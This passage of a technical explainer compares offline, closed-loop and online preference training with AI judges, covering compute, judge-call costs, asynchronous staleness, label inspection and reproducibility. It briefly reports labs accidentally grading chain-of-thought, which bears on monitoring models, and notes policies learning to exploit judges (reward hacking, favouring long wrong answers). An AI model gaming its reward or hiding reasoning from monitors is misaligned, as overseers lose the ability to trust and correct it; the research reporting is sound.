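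Developers have had trouble following the practice consistently. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, notes that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training runs for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI argued that this hadn't damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake, in which a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function when Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time.

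## Compute, delay and human inspection in each variant

Labelling mistakes are easier to catch if the labels are stored for a while before the policy learns from them. But this delay leaves expensive processors idle, and much recent engineering tries to eliminate it. The three variants therefore differ in how much they cost to run and how long people have to inspect the labels.

### What has to run at once

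Offline DPO needs only two models during training, the policy and the reference model, because the response generator and the judge have already finished. If the reference model is fixed, engineers can calculate its probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and then unload it. Closed-loop training alternates between two phases, so the same processors can run the generator and judge first and update the weights afterwards. Online training needs a generator and a scorer for the whole run.

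| Variant | Running while the weights change | Finished beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Trainer, reference model | Generator, judge |
| Closed-loop DPO | Trainer, reference model | Generator and judge, until the next round |
| Online with a frozen reward model | Trainer, generator, reference model, reward model | Judge |
| Online with a live judge | Trainer, generator, reference model, judge | Nothing |

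PPO also runs a value model, the network that predicts its baseline.

Training a model takes much more memory than generating text with it. As a rule of thumb, training with the AdamW optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the processors also hold gradients and running averages, while generation takes about 2. An 8-billion-parameter policy therefore needs about 128 gigabytes to train but only 16 to run, not counting the memory for the text itself. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 processors for training and 8 for generation, but the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes runs with 8 processors for training and 16 for generation.

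### One batch through each system

In offline training, the trainer loads a batch of finished pairs, takes a DPO step and loads the next batch, without waiting for another model.

In closed-loop training, the policy writes responses to all the prompts in a round before the judge scores them. One very long response causes little delay because the generator can work on other prompts in the meantime, so processors sit idle only near the end of each phase. Zhang and colleagues note that this method uses a lot of compute because it repeats generation and labelling in every round.

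In synchronous online training, the trainer waits for the slowest response at every update. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a batch size of 128, eight responses per prompt and a 7-billion-parameter judge. Generation took 71% of each step, judging 7% and weight updates 22%. Across their three tasks, three quarters of the responses ended within about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. Processors that finished early sat idle until the last response was complete.

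A judge that reasons at length would increase judging's share of each step. If judging took ten times as long and nothing else changed, each step would last 63% longer and judging would take up 43% of it. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by sending each response to the judge as soon as it is finished, while the generator works on the others. This suits a judge that scores one response at a time, since one that ranks a whole group has to wait for the group's last response.

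RollPacker reduces the wait for long responses by starting 25% more prompts than it needs, with 25% more responses to each, and keeping the first to finish. Prompts that don't finish in time go into a queue and later run in a separate round with no cut-off. This rescheduling alone made training 1.48 times as fast in one test, with nearly the same accuracy as ordinary synchronous training. With further changes, the full system was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as veRL, a widely used training library. The method discards the slowest responses to each accepted prompt, so it slightly favours short responses, which could add to a judge's length bias.

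### Counting and pricing judge calls

The number of judge calls depends on the training schedule and on how the judge compares responses. The table uses invented but realistic run sizes.

| Run | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| Offline: 60,000 pairs, each in both orders | 120,000 |
| Closed loop: three rounds of 20,000 prompts, four responses each, scored once | 240,000 |
| Online: 12,000 steps of 128 pairs, each in both orders | 3,072,000 |
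| Online: 12,000 steps of 128 prompts, eight responses each, scored once | 12,288,000 |

The last row amounts to 1,024 calls per step. Comparing all eight responses in pairs would take 7,168 calls per step, because eight responses form 28 pairs and each pair needs two calls. Ranking all eight in a single call would take 128 calls per step.

Any number of later runs can reuse the labels from the 120,000 offline calls. They can also train on the 3 million online labels, but only as an offline dataset, because their own policies didn't generate the labeled responses.

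At Lambert's 2026 prices, an AI label costs under a cent and a human label costs a dollar or more. Labeling the offline dataset would therefore cost less than $600 with a model and at least $60,000 with people. Labeling the 1.5 million pairs in the online run would cost less than about $15,000 with a model and more than $1.5 million with people. If a single score also costs under a cent, the scores for the largest run in the table would cost less than $123,000.

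These figures have changed a great deal since Lee and colleagues made their estimate in 2023. They assumed two GPT-4 calls per label, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. At $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, that comes to

$$2\times(0.830\times\$0.03+0.061\times\$0.06)\approx\$0.06.$$

They put the cost of a human label at $0.67, more than ten times that of an AI label. Lambert's prices imply a ratio of more than a hundred, but the ratio depends on how much the judge writes. At 2023 prices, 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 61 would have raised the cost of an AI label from 6 cents to 29, so a label from a judge that reasons at length may cost more than Lambert's figure even today.

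Delay can matter more than price. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a training system for agents that use tools, recommends its prompted judge mainly for evaluation, on the grounds that calling a hosted judge for every response would slow training considerably and improve the signal only slightly. For scoring during training, it offers a small text classifier, which is much like returning to a frozen reward model. Other developers run the judge on their own processors. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports GRPO experiments with two open-weight judges, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. Nvidia ran its judges on the same cluster as the trainer and the generators, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

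A live judge can also fail during a run. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the judge is one of several separate scoring services. The system gives a reward of zero to a response that can't be scored, but tries again if a service breaks down. If outages also led to a reward of zero, the policy would learn to avoid whatever it happened to write during one.

### Letting generation run ahead of training

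In asynchronous training, the generator writes the next batch while the trainer learns from the previous one. If generation and scoring take time $G$ per batch and the weight updates take time $U$, a synchronous step takes $G+U$ and an asynchronous step takes the longer of the two. If each task keeps the same processors, this can save at most half the time. But the policy learns from responses that are at least one update old, so the data are slightly off-policy.

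Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, tested this on a chatbot trained with AI labels. They sampled responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, had GPT-4o compare them, and trained a reward model on its choices. They then ran online DPO on eight H100 processors, one for generation and seven for training. According to GPT-4o, the synchronous and asynchronous policies both beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, but the asynchronous run took 38% less time. By the formula above, weight updates would have taken 62% of a synchronous step, and the generator would still have been idle for 38% of the asynchronous run.

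The paper also reports training a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, where a program checked the answers. Asynchronous training cut the time from 218 to 129 minutes and reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the synchronous run. The paper calls this 68% faster and the chatbot run 38% faster, but the first figure is the increase in speed and the second is the reduction in time. Measured as time saved, the gains are similar, at 41% and 38%.

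Asynchronous training might have shown a smaller advantage against well-tuned synchronous baselines. In the chatbot test, the synchronous run left the processor used for generation idle during training and the other seven idle during generation. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that the best synchronous libraries would probably outperform their own setup.

Asynchronous training still leaves hardware idle when generation and weight updates take different amounts of time. In one experiment, which trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, weight updates took twice as long as generation. The generator therefore wrote four responses to each prompt instead of two, and the policy trained on the best and worst. It reached the same win rate in half as many steps, and the run was about 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training. When generation is slower, the trainer can instead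 use each batch for two or three updates. Both changes moved the policy further from its starting point for the same win rate, and so used up some of the KL budget that limits reward hacking.

### How old the responses can be

Noukhovitch and colleagues found that responses one or two updates old did almost no harm, while much older ones slowed learning. Online DPO tolerated old responses better than the policy-gradient methods did, and larger policies tolerated them better than smaller ones.

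Too much delay can also make training collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying the learning rate and the synchronisation interval $s$. The table gives the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

| Learning rate | $s=8$ | $s=16$ | $s=32$ |
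|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product of the learning rate and $s$. Runs with a product of up to $1.6\times10^{-6}$ were stable, and runs at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. This makes sense because the product roughly measures how far the weights can move before the generator gets a new copy of them. Among the runs that collapsed, a lower learning rate delayed the collapse but a smaller $s$ did not.

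This makes short trial runs unreliable. At $s=32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a trial of 200 updates would have ended well before the collapse, and the reward could rise at first in the unstable runs. Song and colleagues therefore recommend testing the chosen settings over the full intended length. The collapse times are approximate because they can only be multiples of $s$ and most settings had one run. The rewards came from a program, so a noisy judge might shift the boundary.

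Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the instability to the probability ratios that correct a policy gradient for old responses. If the policy has moved far, a few responses get enormous weights and the rest hardly count. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a weight of 9 and the others 1, the effective sample size falls to 2.9. Huang, Zhang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and choose a baseline that limits noise in the updates. They report stable training with responses up to 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code with fewer samples.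 The acceptable age of a response therefore depends heavily on the update rule.

GRPO is awkward to run asynchronously even with a correction. As *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, GRPO can't use any response until the whole group is finished, so the quick responses grow stale while they wait for the slow ones.

Developers have settled on different compromises. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that labels each response with the version number of the weights that generated it. The trainer discards responses more than one update old and waits if too few remain. Nvidia used asynchronous training in every reinforcement learning stage of Nemotron 3 Super and replaced the generator's weights without waiting for unfinished responses, so the policy could change partway through a response. The Instella-MoE developers trained instruction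 following asynchronously but returned to synchronous training for a stage in which a teacher model scored the policy's text.

Generation and training can partly overlap without using old responses. RollPacker begins calculating gradients for finished prompts while others are in progress, but doesn't change the weights until every prompt is done. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes another system that generates and trains at the same time while staying strictly on-policy.

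### When people can look at the labels

Reviewers can take as long as they need to inspect an offline dataset before training starts. Reading all 60,000 pairs at a minute each would take 1,000 hours, so in practice people read samples and use programs to search the rest. A random sample of 300 labels has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of them. If reviewers find a fault, they can remove the affected pairs or have the judge relabel them before the policy learns from the mistake.

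Between closed-loop rounds, people can inspect the pairs for the next round. The first round of self-rewarding training had 3,964 pairs, which one person could read in about 66 hours. But every check delays the next round, and any fault missed in an earlier round has already affected the weights.

In online training, labels take effect almost immediately. Reading all 1.5 million pairs in the example would take one person about 13 working years. People can still sample the logs, and they can learn as much from 300 labels about a recent stretch of training as about a fixed dataset. But the policy keeps training between checks. If reviewers check every 500 steps, it may have trained on 64,000 faulty pairs by the time they find the problem. They then have to halt the run, return to an earlier saved version and repeat the lost training. In an asynchronous run, they also have to discard the responses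 that are waiting to be used.

Inspecting the policy is a partial substitute for inspecting the labels it was trained on. Before choosing among saved versions of Olmo 3 Think, Ai2's staff asked each one a series of informal questions, which *Olmo 3* calls "vibe-tests". Such tests find obvious problems more reliably than rare ones. Lee and colleagues read a dozen examples for their saved policies. A sample of that size would reveal a fault 72% of the time if it occurred in 10% of responses, but only 11% of the time if it occurred in 1%.

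### Repeating a run after the judge changes

An offline dataset stores its judge's scores, so anyone with a copy of UltraFeedback can train on its GPT-4 scores even if the provider has changed or withdrawn that version of GPT-4. Extending the dataset in the same way would still require that version.

A new online run produces new responses, so the judge must be available to score them. Lee and colleagues warned in 2024 that others might not be able to reproduce their results exactly, because the PaLM 2 models on Google's cloud service could change. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the training reward for factual questions depends on one dated version of GPT-4o, which decides whether each answer matches a reference. Using a dated version prevents silent changes only while the provider offers that version. The paper also cautions that a weaker judge might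 accept long wrong answers, which the policy would learn to write, so a replacement judge could lead to a different policy.

A complete log that includes the judge's answers lets someone repeat the same updates in the same order, as Tang and colleagues did. It doesn't let them test a different learning rate, because the policy would soon generate responses that aren't in the log. Asynchronous training makes an exact repeat even harder, since small differences in timing determine which version of the weights generates each response. In *Laminar* (2025), each generator fetches new weights when it finishes its own batch, so generators can be using different versions at the same time.

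Researchers who use a judge with public weights don't depend on a provider if they also keep the prompt, the sampling settings and the software version. AgentTune draws the judge's prompt at random for each call to stop the policy from fitting a particular wording, so researchers have to log the prompt used in each call.

If a hosted judge changes during a run, the effect depends on the update rule. If the judge starts giving every response a slightly higher score, GRPO's updates stay the same because it subtracts the group's average. A value model would still predict the old scores, so training would reinforce nearly every response, good or bad, until the value model adjusted. Engineers can watch for such changes by sending the judge the same few hundred stored responses at regular intervals. Judges sometimes change their verdicts on identical prompts, so the warning sign is a higher rate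 of disagreement with the stored verdicts than repeated calls showed at the start of the run.
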